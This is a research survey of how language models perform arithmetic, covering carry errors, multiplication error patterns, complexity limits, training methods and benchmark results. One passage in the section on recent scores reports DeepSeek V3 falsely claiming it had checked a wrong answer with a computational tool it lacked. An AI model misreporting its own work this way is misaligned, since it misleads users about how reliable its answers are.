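Here *r*₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, *r*₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so the hundreds digit of the answer is 5 + 1 = 6.

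The model's internal values in the last layer lay roughly in order of the carry potential, which suggests that the model represents the fraction as well as the whole-number carry. Wen and colleagues proposed that the model estimates the carry potential with some random error and then rounds down. If so, wrong digits should be rare when the potential is near 1.5 and common when it is close to a whole number. Their formula, with a typical estimation error of about 0.05, explained 80% of the variation in the error rate. It gives about a one in three chance of a wrong digit at a potential of 1.02, almost always from a dropped carry, and practically no chance at 1.51. Most wrong digits were off by exactly one.

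Digital circuits avoid this problem by keeping a gap between the voltages that count as 0 and those that count as 1. The model's carry signal has no such gap, so potentials of 0.99 and 1.01 are both valid, even though they are almost the same and require different digits.

Two further experiments support this account. Pushing the model's internal values toward a higher carry changed the digit it wrote, and a smaller push was enough when the potential was already near a boundary. The researchers also rebuilt each digit from probes for the column sum and the carry, which gave the right digit 86.7% of the time. Substituting the true column sum raised this to 90.5%, while substituting the true carry instead raised it to 96.0%, so the carry was the main weak point. When the model wrote a wrong digit, the right information was often still present, but not always in usable form. The best overall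 version of the researchers' correction method repaired only about 30% of the errors.

### Multiplication and "Close enough?"

Long multiplication also ends in a column addition, so the same kind of carry error might explain its mistakes. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day tested this on five small models in October 2026. They used 16,991 problems, ranging from one-digit by one-digit to three-digit by four-digit multiplication. They included every pair of numbers up to two digits by two digits and random samples of the longer problems. Each prompt contained only the multiplication and an equals sign, and the models had at most ten tokens for the answer, which left no room for intermediate steps.

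| Model | Accuracy | Wrong tens digits that were odd or even like the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

Accuracy falls steeply as the numbers get longer, which the overall figures don't show. Gemma got 40% of the two-digit by two-digit products right and 0.8% of the three-digit by four-digit ones. Results from models this small don't indicate how accurate the best current systems are, particularly when those systems write out their steps, but small models make enough mistakes to study.

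Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were usually close, off by an average of 1.1%. For 345 × 678, which is 233,910, an error of that size would be about 2,600. Someone checking whether the answer looked about right would probably miss the error.

The pattern of wrong digits depended on the column. Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times, and in 92.7% of those cases the wrong and right digits were both even or both odd. If the right digit was 4, for example, the model was much more likely to write 2 or 6 than 3 or 5. Chance would give about 44%, because only four of the nine possible wrong digits match in this way. The effect was weaker in the units column, where 89.8% of the errors matched but 79.1% were expected to, since most products are even and the model favoured even digits. The matching disappeared in the two highest columns, where most errors were off by exactly one (64% in the ten-thousands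 and 85% in the hundred-thousands). That looks more like a faulty carry, although only the longest products have digits in those columns.

Bolton and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.5-2B tracks a digit's parity (whether it is odd or even) more reliably than the digit itself. That would fit a representation with a circle of period 2, but they haven't yet tested this by intervening inside the model. The pattern was strong in only one of the five models, and the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B showed less of it but was more accurate. Tokenization can't fully explain the pattern, because Gemma reads one digit at a time, as the Qwen models do, and didn't show it. Llama normally groups up to three digits, and putting spaces between the digits didn't produce the pattern, though Llama's accuracy may have been too low for the pattern to show.

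The carry formula from addition, when fitted to Qwen3.5-2B's products of two-digit numbers, predicted the error rate worse than a flat line would have. One likely reason is that carries vary far more in multiplication. When three numbers are added, the carry into a column is never more than 2, but in 99 × 99 the tens column passes on 17. The model also has to form the partial products before it can add them, a procedure that ordinary training often fails to teach. Carries still made the problems harder. The model answered correctly more often on products that need none, such as 40 × 22, than on products like 99 × 55, which carries in three columns.

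## Does the difficulty lie in the architecture or in the training?

For products of a few digits, the difficulty lies mainly in the training. A small transformer that fails on almost all four-digit products after ordinary training gets 99% of them right when researchers add one extra training signal. The architecture more firmly limits how long a program the network can run in a single forward pass. It also affects which methods the network is likely to learn, which matters most when the numbers are longer than those in the training examples.

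### Why the middle digits are hardest

The sixteen partial products of 1,234 × 5,678 fall into seven columns:

| Column | Partial products | Column sum | Carry in | Total | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 4×8 | 32 | 0 | 32 | 2 |
| Tens | 4×7, 3×8 | 52 | 3 | 55 | 5 |
| Hundreds | 4×6, 3×7, 2×8 | 61 | 5 | 66 | 6 |
| Thousands | 4×5, 3×6, 2×7, 1×8 | 60 | 6 | 66 | 6 |
| Ten-thousands | 3×5, 2×6, 1×7 | 34 | 6 | 40 | 0 |
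| Hundred-thousands | 2×5, 1×6 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| Millions | 1×5 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, give the general rule. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero, and call them *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ. The column sum *s*ₖ adds up every product *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ for which *i* + *j* = *k*. Then, with *r* for the carry and *t* for the total:

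*t*ₖ = *s*ₖ + *r*ₖ₋₁

digit = *t*ₖ mod 10, and *r*ₖ = *t*ₖ / 10, rounded down

The units digit depends only on 4 × 8. The thousands digit depends on the four products in its own column and, through the carries, on the six products to the right of it. An error in one carry can also change several digits to the left. If the carry into the ten-thousands column were 5 instead of 6, the total there would be 39 instead of 40, and the answer would be 6,996,652, with three wrong digits. Researchers call this a long-range dependency, because a digit of the answer depends on digits that may be far away in the text.

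Heuristics such as estimating an answer's rough size or working out its last digit help only with the digits at its two ends. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in small transformers trained to multiply binary numbers. With 12-digit numbers, accuracy dropped substantially in the middle of the product even when the digits at the beginning and end were correct.

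### What a single forward pass can compute

Complexity theorists compare transformers to circuits made of threshold gates. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and outputs a 1 if the count reaches a set number. The depth of a circuit is the longest chain of gates between input and output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve without getting deeper as the input gets longer. The number of gates can grow, but no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

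Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a circuit of this kind can simulate a transformer that has a fixed number of layers and answers without reading back any of its own output. The proof also assumes that the length in bits of the numbers inside the transformer grows only with the logarithm of the input length, and that the feedforward parts (the MLPs) use memory proportional to the size of their input. A transformer processes all positions in a text in parallel, so the number of sequential steps depends on the number of layers and not on the length of the text.

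The theorem concerns what happens as inputs get longer and longer, so a particular network may still solve short cases of a problem outside TC⁰.

Integer multiplication lies inside TC⁰. No partial product depends on another, so a circuit can calculate all of them at once, and threshold gates can then add them in a fixed number of stages. Depth alone therefore doesn't prevent a transformer from multiplying in one pass. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows how to construct a transformer of constant depth that multiplies *n*-digit numbers. Its width, the number of values it holds for each token, grows with *n*², so the construction doesn't provide one network of fixed size that works for every length.

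Numerical precision matters too. Feng and colleagues also prove that if the number of bits per value stays constant as the inputs get longer, a transformer of fixed depth can multiply only if its width grows faster than any polynomial, because individual neurons can't store the large intermediate sums. Adding two numbers remains feasible under the same restriction. The restriction has some practical relevance because operators often run models with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers to save computing power. When the researchers reduced the precision of Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy fell more on multiplication and on sums of many numbers than on sums of two.

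Running an arbitrary program is a harder problem. The class P contains everything an ordinary program can decide in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Some problems in P are at least as hard as all the others, and running any given program for a set number of steps is one of them. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, no transformer that meets Merrill and Sabharwal's conditions can do this in one pass for inputs of every length. Most theorists expect that TC⁰ is smaller, but nobody had proved it by August 2026, when Kolaitis and Sengupta published their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. The intuition is that a program may take a million steps, each depending on earlier ones, and a network has far fewer layers than that.

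### What written steps add

A model that writes a chain of thought gets another forward pass for every token. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much this helps. If the number of written tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the gain is slight at most. If the number grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can simulate any machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input once from start to end. With a polynomial number of tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

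The last result assumes an idealised form of attention, which spreads its weight equally over the positions with the top score, and a slightly modified rescaling of values between layers. The proof constructs a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine, including the symbol written and the direction of movement. To find the symbol the machine is now reading, the transformer adds up the recorded movements to get the current tape position, then uses attention to find the last step at which the machine was there and retrieve the symbol it wrote. The transformer therefore writes *t* tokens to imitate *t* steps of the machine.

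*Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) describes a construction closer to an ordinary program. Each line of the program has its own group of attention heads, which are units that independently look up earlier positions. The heads fetch the values the line uses from memory recorded earlier in the text. A multiplication takes several rounds. In each round, an MLP carries out one iteration of long multiplication, and the transformer writes down the updated partial product for the next round.

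Amiri and colleagues studied how few steps a transformer must write out to multiply, assuming "hard" attention, in which each head attends to only one position at a time. To get the middle digit of a product of two *N*-digit binary numbers, such a transformer must write a number of tokens at least proportional to *N*. The school method takes about *N*² steps, but they found a procedure based on the Fourier transform that takes about *N* log *N*. Small transformers trained on this procedure succeeded at every length tested, up to 16 binary digits, while those trained to answer directly did not generalise.

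This lower bound is compatible with Feng and colleagues' construction, which needs no written steps, because the two results assume different kinds of attention. The lower bound assumes hard attention, which can't average over many positions as the softmax attention in real models can. Without written steps, hard attention is therefore limited to a weaker class of circuits that has no threshold gates. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether softmax attention could allow much shorter chains of thought that a network could also learn in practice.

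All these constructions prove that suitable weights exist. They give no assurance that training will find them.

### Ordinary training and four-digit products

Bai and colleagues tested this by training transformers from scratch on four-digit by four-digit multiplication. They used 80,800 training problems and wrote all numbers backwards, units digit first, which makes carrying easier.

The smaller network had two layers with four attention heads each. After ordinary training, which used only the problems and their answers, it got fewer than 1% of products entirely right. About 81% of the individual digits were correct, and that figure stayed the same after 60 epochs, or passes through the training data. A network with twelve layers and eight heads did no better.

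The two-layer network first learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one. It eventually learned the hundreds digit, but never the four digits from the thousands to the millions. By then all the errors came from those four digits, so all further adjustments to the weights did too, yet the network's accuracy on them still didn't improve. Bai and colleagues conclude that training had reached a local optimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the error even though a much better solution exists.

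The researchers then trained the same two-layer design with a method called implicit chain of thought. At first, the training examples included the working before the answer. For 12 × 34, the working was 48 and 360, with a running sum of 408. At each epoch, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the problem and answer remained. After 13 epochs, the network got every test problem right without writing any steps.

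The successful network learned to store partial products and retrieve them later. In its first layer, each attention head reads a pair of digits, one from each factor, and stores information about their product at the current position in the text. Heads in the second layer then read from the positions that hold the products needed for the next digit of the answer. The hundreds digit of 1,234 × 5,678, for example, depends on 2 × 8, 3 × 7 and 4 × 6, plus the carry from the tens. According to the attention patterns, the network stores 2 × 8 at the position of the 8 in 5,678 and the other two products at the position of the 6. It stores 3 × 8 and 4 × 7, which determine most of the carry, at the position of the first answer digit it writes.

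Two further tests support this account. When the researchers changed one digit of a factor, the scores for the middle digits of the answer responded as they should in the successful network, but some of those responses were missing in the failed one. A probe could also read the column total *t* much more accurately from the successful network than from the failed one. That network also arranged the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on another, which fits the circles of period 2 and 5 found in larger models.

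If a missing column total was the problem, then training the network to track it should help. Bai and colleagues attached a simple linear predictor to two of the heads in the second layer and trained it to output the total for each column. They added its error to the usual loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = loss on the answer + λ × average of (*z* − *t*)²

Here *z* is the prediction, *t* is the true total and λ sets how much the extra part counts. With this change, the two-layer network reached 99% without any written steps in its training data. It learned the digits from the outside in, ending with the hundred-thousands digit.

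The two-layer network that learned to multiply four-digit numbers had the same architecture as the one that failed, so the architecture can't have caused the failure. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy is narrow. Someone has to know which intermediate value matters and calculate it for every training example, and the researchers tested only four-digit numbers.

Their evidence that size doesn't help is weaker. They tested one larger network, which was still tiny by today's standards, and cite earlier work in which a fine-tuned model with 2 billion parameters levelled off at 95%. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, a news article about the research, went further, reporting that even state-of-the-art systems fail at four-digit multiplication. The informal *LLM Mental Math* test showed that this is no longer true of the best models.

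### Teaching digit positions and single steps

A person adding two numbers on paper first lines up the columns. A transformer has to work out which digits belong together from position embeddings, lists of numbers that indicate where each token is in the text. These usually encode a token's distance from the start of the text, so they don't directly show that the units digits of two numbers belong in the same column.

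McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, wrote the numbers backwards and counted digits from the start of each number instead, so all units digits shared one embedding, all tens digits another, and so on. During training they began the count at a random value between 1 and 100, so the network practised with high positions even on short numbers. Networks trained on sums of up to 20 digits could handle sums of 120 digits, six times as long. The previous best was two and a half times the training length.

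Accuracy on numbers longer than those in training rose further, from 92.9% to 99.1%, when the researchers reused the same layer many times in a loop and fed the original problem back in at each pass. Multiplication remained harder, and they studied it only for numbers of up to 15 digits. Better position embeddings can't by themselves overcome the difficulty of multiplication in the hard-attention transformers that Amiri and colleagues analysed, because their lower bound for multiplication holds for any embeddings.

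Another approach is to train a model on the individual steps of the algorithm. In *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution*, Ben Slama and Armetta (2026) taught Llama 3.2 3B four small skills: multiplying two digits, adding a carry, picking out a given digit of a number and attaching a digit to the left of a number. They then trained it on 1,800 worked examples of multiplying a four- to six-digit number by a single digit. The model got 42.1% of new problems right, compared with 13.5% for a model trained on the worked examples alone.

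The model scored at least 99% on each skill before it began the worked examples. Multiplying a five-digit number takes roughly 30 such steps, and if each independently succeeded 99% of the time, about 74% of the answers would be right. The actual result was lower, which suggests that the model also had trouble combining the steps. It often stopped before finishing, so the researchers prompted it to continue, up to ten times. Some of the improvement may have come from these prompts rather than from practising the skills.

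Training on intermediate steps still greatly reduces the number of examples needed and makes training more robust, according to *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025). The same paper reviews earlier attempts to get transformers to do arithmetic on numbers longer than those in training, using reversed digits, position markers and written steps. These transformers typically handled numbers two to three times the training length, with high but imperfect accuracy.

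### Programs written into the weights

Some researchers set a transformer's weights by hand instead of training it. In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues designed a transformer that acts as a simple computer when its output is repeatedly fed back in. The input contains both the instructions and the memory, and a fixed number of layers carries out each instruction.

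By 2026 such designs could run ordinary software. Tzamos (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, describes a transformer that executes C code for millions of steps in seconds without calling an outside tool. *Loom* (2026) reports that this transformer has seven layers, holds only 36 values per token, and contains in its weights an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level language that C can be compiled into. The transformer reads the program as tokens and writes out a record of each step. A faster way of searching this record keeps the computation per step from growing in proportion to the record's length. Loom's own design instead keeps the program and its data in a fixed-size block of memory, so longer runs don't need more space.

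Other projects put a processor inside an existing language model. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists two, QwenPU and Qwenputer, that do this with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) adds exact circuits to pretrained models without further training. These circuits increase the arithmetic in a forward pass by less than 0.1%, and the model resumes its sentence correctly after a calculation in 98% to 100% of cases. According to the paper, calling Python is still simpler wherever the surrounding software allows it. Built-in circuits are useful mainly where security rules forbid running outside code, or where pausing to call a tool would delay many requests being processed together.

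These machines show that a transformer with the right weights can execute a long program without error if it runs repeatedly. They are weak evidence about what language models can learn, because engineers supplied the procedure.

### How architecture affects learning

Even when suitable weights exist, some architectures make them harder to find. Amiri and colleagues explain part of the difficulty with a measure called sensitivity, which counts how many bits of the input would change the output if flipped one at a time. Deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s is highly sensitive, because flipping any bit changes the answer. Computing the middle digits of a product is also highly sensitive.

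Hahn and Rofin, whose work Amiri and colleagues build on, showed that a transformer can represent such functions only with very finely tuned weights. Small changes to those weights cause large errors, and training, which makes many small, noisy adjustments, rarely settles on them when the inputs are long. Writing out the steps greatly reduces the problem because each step then depends on only a few earlier tokens. This may also help explain why transformers learned the digits of an answer at different speeds in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026), which describes the learning of each digit as semi-independent.

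*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) makes a stronger case against the architecture. Wei argues that multiplication has no inherent long-range dependency, since a person doing it on paper works only with neighbouring digits. The dependency appears when researchers write the problem as a single line of text and ask for the answer in a fixed number of stages.

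To demonstrate this, Wei placed the partial products of two binary numbers on a grid and trained a neural cellular automaton, a small network of 321 parameters that updates each cell using only the cells around it. At each step, partial products move diagonally towards their column and carries move one place along. The software then rounds each cell to a whole number, much as a digital circuit restores its voltages.

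Wei also trained a transformer with 6,625 parameters on the same grid. It learned to predict single steps perfectly but failed when it had to repeat them on larger grids. Wei's explanation is that attention divides its weight among all the cells, so a pattern learned on a small grid no longer fits one with many more cells.

The table shows how far each trained network got beyond the lengths it had practised:

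| Method | Task | Longest in training | Longest tested | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on column totals (Bai and colleagues) | Multiplication | 4 digits | 4 digits | 99% |
| Practice on separate skills (Ben Slama and Armetta) | Multiplication by one digit | 6 digits | 6 digits | 42.1% |
| Digit positions (McLeish and colleagues) | Addition | 20 digits | 100 digits | Up to 99% |
| Transformer on a grid (Wei) | Binary multiplication | 6 bits | Longer than 6 bits | 0% |
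| Cellular automaton (Wei) | Binary multiplication | 6 bits | 4,096 bits | 100% |

The automaton's result is impressive, since a 4,096-bit number has more than 1,200 decimal digits, though Wei tested only 50 pairs at that length. The comparison also favours the automaton in some ways. Its grid starts with the partial products already calculated and arranged so that the relevant cells are next to each other, and its training examples come from a program that already carries out the correct procedure. The transformer was far smaller than any language model, and its input was not laid out to suit it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that architecture affects whether a learned step stays reliable over thousands of repetitions, but not that a large transformer could never learn a step that reliable.

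## How accurately do models calculate when they write out the steps?

The best current models can multiply 20-digit numbers correctly when they write out the steps, and in the newest comparison they made mistakes only on sums of 300 digits or more. Accuracy still falls as calculations get longer, and it depends heavily on the model and how much it writes.

### The newest scores

*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) compared ten language models on 220 problems registered in advance. The problems were sums of numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits, with twenty problems for each length. Models could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All three got every product right and made errors only on sums of numbers with 300 or 1,000 digits.

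GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers were complete, stayed well within the token limit and had the same form as its correct ones, so a reader would have had no sign that they were wrong. A program would have added those numbers correctly, which suggests that the model wasn't running one in the background.

Five models with downloadable weights scored between 149 and 199, losing points mostly because they ran out of tokens on long problems. The tiny Qwen3.5-0.8B got 23 right when it answered directly but only 3 when it wrote out its steps, because it couldn't carry out each step reliably.

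In sanand0's informal test in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 calculated all seven products correctly in all five attempts. The hardest was 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 32 out of 35, and Amazon Nova 2 Lite scored 10. In the original results from May 2025, reported in *are llms any good at mental math*, only 5 of 50 models could multiply two seven-digit numbers, and none got credit for the hardest product. That zero is unreliable because the correct answer, 121,932,631,112,635,269, is too large for JavaScript's floating-point numbers to represent exactly, so the answer key contained a rounded version.

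A model's claim to have checked its answer is weak evidence that the answer is right. In a 2025 transcript, DeepSeek V3 wrote that it had cross-checked its seven-digit multiplication with "a reliable computational tool", but it had no such tool, and its answer was wrong by about 174 million.

Models score lower on everyday questions, partly because they must also choose a formula and round correctly. Omni Calculator, a company that makes online calculators, tests models on 500 practical problems in a benchmark called ORCA. In its early 2026 round, Gemini 3 Flash got 72.8% right, Grok 4.1 60.2%, DeepSeek V3.2 55.2% and ChatGPT 5.2 54.0%, according to *AI Still Can't Add Up* (2026), an AI-generated news article in The Daily Perspective. Calculation mistakes made up 39.8% of the errors, so roughly 16 in every 100 answers were wrong because of arithmetic. These models are older than the leaders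 in Mohsenvand's comparison.

### Arithmetic load

A controlled benchmark seems to contradict the perfect scores. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, gave models 10,000 multiplications as text, as images and, where possible, as audio. Accuracy was often close to zero once a measure they call arithmetic load passed 100. The models read the numbers with more than 99% accuracy in every format, so the errors came from the calculation.

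Arithmetic load, *C*, is a rough stand-in for the number of operations in a multiplication:

*C* = (total digits in both factors) × (non-zero digits in both factors)

Zeros count for less because multiplying by zero adds nothing to the answer. Balter and colleagues then fitted a curve for each model:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(*β*₀ + *β*₁*C*))

For GPT-5.4 with typed numbers, *β*₀ is 11.08 and *β*₁ is −0.161, which gives an even chance of a correct answer at a load of about 69. Grok 4.20 reached that point at 70 and GPT-4o at 53. The table applies the GPT-5.4 curve to four products. The last two rows extrapolate well beyond the loads of 1 to 100 in the original tests.

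| Product | Total digits | Non-zero digits | Load | GPT-5.4, by the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 × 36 | 4 | 4 | 16 | Over 99.9% |
| 1,234 × 5,678 | 8 | 8 | 64 | 68% |
| 987,654,321 × 123,456,789 | 18 | 18 | 324 | Practically 0% |
| 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970 | 20 | 18 | 360 | Practically 0% |

By this curve, GPT-5.4 would fail on the product that GPT-5.5 got right in all five attempts. The results differ partly because Balter and colleagues did not test any of the three models that got perfect scores in June.

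The amount of reasoning probably matters more. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes in the same benchmark at any load up to 100, so Balter and colleagues tested it at loads up to 400. It started making mistakes only around 360, on problems like the one in the last row. It also wrote at least ten times as many tokens as the other models and took over an hour on tests that they finished in minutes. Balter and colleagues don't report the other models' reasoning settings, but a drop at 100 can't be a general limit, because one model in the same test avoided it.

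Hidden tool use could also have contributed to the perfect scores, since sanand0 describes no controls against it. The product of 987,654,321 and 123,456,789 may well appear in training text, because the numbers are such a neat pair. Mohsenvand's results are less open to both objections. Three models got all twenty products of 20-digit numbers right, and a typical pair of that length has a load of about 1,450.

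Load also doesn't account for shortcuts. For example, 49 × 51 is quicker to calculate as 50² − 1 than column by column. On 144 problems chosen to suit particular methods, with an average load of 177, the larger of two Qwen models still got 58% of the typed problems right.

Balter and colleagues found that the two Qwen models became less accurate after training on about a thousand worked examples of a single method, such as column multiplication or rounding and adjusting. The larger model's result changed from right to wrong in 117 cases and from wrong to right in 4. For the smaller model, the figures were 113 and 1. Training on the general layout of a worked solution, with no particular method, also reduced accuracy.

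### Thousands of tokens for one calculation

*Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2026) measured how much written reasoning eight leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, used on nine kinds of task with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. Almost all the models compared and sorted numbers perfectly, and they did well at addition and averages even with little or no reasoning.

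The models differed in how accurately they calculated products, quotients, powers and standard deviations. The researchers scored these tasks by roughly the share of significant digits that were correct before the first error. No model without long reasoning scored above 60%, or nine correct digits out of fifteen. Models with long reasoning did much better, but they used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens per calculation. Multiplying two 15-digit numbers by the school method takes 225 single-digit multiplications, so even 5,000 tokens is about 22 for each one.

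The researchers told the models not to use calculators, and the visible reasoning appeared to follow that instruction. Because they couldn't check what the companies' systems did out of view, they treat the scores as upper bounds.

Their proposed remedy, BitTokens, gives each number a single token whose internal values spell out the number in binary. It uses the same 64-bit floating-point format as most programs:

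- 1 bit gives the sign.
- 11 bits give the exponent, which sets the scale.
- 52 bits give the significand, which holds the digits.

The number −6.5, for instance, is −1.625 × 2². Its sign bit is 1, its exponent field stores 1,025 (the format adds 1,023 to the exponent), and its significand bits begin 101, because 0.625 is 1/2 + 1/8. Each bit becomes one value in the network's input, and the bits of the number's reciprocal follow to make division easier. When the network's next token is a number, a separate output layer predicts all its bits at once.

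An earlier encoding called FoNE represents numbers as angles on circles, much like the circles researchers found inside GPT-J. This makes addition easy, but Kreitner and colleagues prove that multiplication has no similar shortcut. To multiply, a network has to recover the digits from the angles, multiply them, and convert the result back into angles. In their experiments, FoNE learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division.

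Small networks trained from scratch with BitTokens became nearly perfect at comparisons and all four basic arithmetic operations. They still had trouble with powers and standard deviations, which chain several operations. Ordinary digit tokens worked better for averages, probably because writing an answer digit by digit gives the network several forward passes.

BitTokens are also limited to the 15 to 17 significant digits that floating-point numbers can hold. The 18-digit answer that caused an error in sanand0's answer key wouldn't fit either. Kreitner and colleagues tested only small networks. A commercial model would also need software to recognise numbers in ordinary text and decide how to print them.

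### Slipped columns and missed carries

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add pairs of random numbers, with 100 problems at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model working without code, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell well below 100% accuracy on longer sums. The prompt asked for just the answer, so some models may have written little or no working.

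The first kind of error, misalignment, happens when a model shifts one number sideways before adding. The sum 555,555 + 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted a number by three places, which fits the three-digit tokens that some models use. For some models, the error rate rose and fell in a regular pattern as the numbers got longer, so a longer sum could be easier than a shorter one.

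The other kind is a close carry error, in which the model carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. Small models make the same mistake when they answer in a single pass. Together, the two kinds of error explained 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

Errors on close carries behaved largely as if they were independent. When the digits are random, about one column in five has a close carry, so a 100-digit sum contains about 19. A model that got each one wrong 1% of the time would get them all right about 83% of the time.

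### How small errors add up

That calculation uses the rule that *n* independent steps, each with probability *p* of success, all succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. The last column of the table shows how hard it is to achieve a high success rate.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of 1,000 correct steps | Steps with a 50% chance of success | Steps with a 99% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.004% | 69 | 1 |
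| 99.9% | 37% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 90% | 6,931 | 100 |
| 99.999% | 99% | 69,314 | 1,005 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99.9% to 99.99% makes the manageable task ten times longer, even though the improvement looks tiny on a test of single steps. In Sinha and colleagues' test of long sums, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps at 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the simple formula, these results imply accuracy per step of 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.81% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point, although GPT-5 managed 18 times as many steps.

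GPT-6.1 Sol got three of the forty sums of 300 and 1,000 digits wrong. Those sums had 26,000 columns of digits in total, so if each wrong answer began with one slip, the model slipped about once in 8,700 columns.

The formula assumes that the model never corrects itself. If a model gets 99.9% of steps right and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective accuracy per step is 99.99%. Its chance of finishing 1,000 steps correctly then rises from 37% to 90%.

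It also assumes that errors are independent. If a model averages one error per 1,000 steps but its errors come in bursts of ten, it has only one burst per 10,000 steps, and about 90% of its 1,000-step runs contain no error. Misaligned addition produces somewhat similar bursts, since one bad shift spoils a whole row of digits.

Sinha and colleagues found that a model's accuracy also depends on the record of its own earlier answers. They replaced those answers with invented ones, varied how many were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy on the hundredth turn. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that a network trained to continue text plausibly will tend to follow mistakes with more mistakes. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect with a clean record, but errors in the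 record still made them less accurate.

Self-conditioning makes a model less likely to recover after its first mistake. It doesn't change the chance of a perfect run, which depends only on how the model performs before any mistake. Qwen3 models with long reasoning switched on avoided the problem, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. They reasoned about the new turn without referring back to those answers.

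### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about long execution concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, you move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the target peg, and then move the others on top of it. Each added disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives a total of 2ⁿ − 1. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

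In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with a few more they solved almost none of the puzzles. As they approached that point, they wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt made no real difference. The researchers concluded that the models had fundamental limits in exact computation and didn't reason consistently.

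Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the test instead. Lawsen, who credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, pointed out that models sometimes cut their answers short with a note that the full list of moves would be too long. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens also leaves room for only 12 or 13 disks. Another puzzle, River Crossing, asks for a way to ferry pairs of people across a river under rules about who may be together. The test included cases with more than five pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution.

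The objection to River Crossing was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases, along with Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But output limits can't explain the failures at eight disks, where the full list of 255 moves needs only about 2,550 tokens. Models typically made their first illegal or wrong move around move 40. When *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the basic test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models, none cut its answer short.

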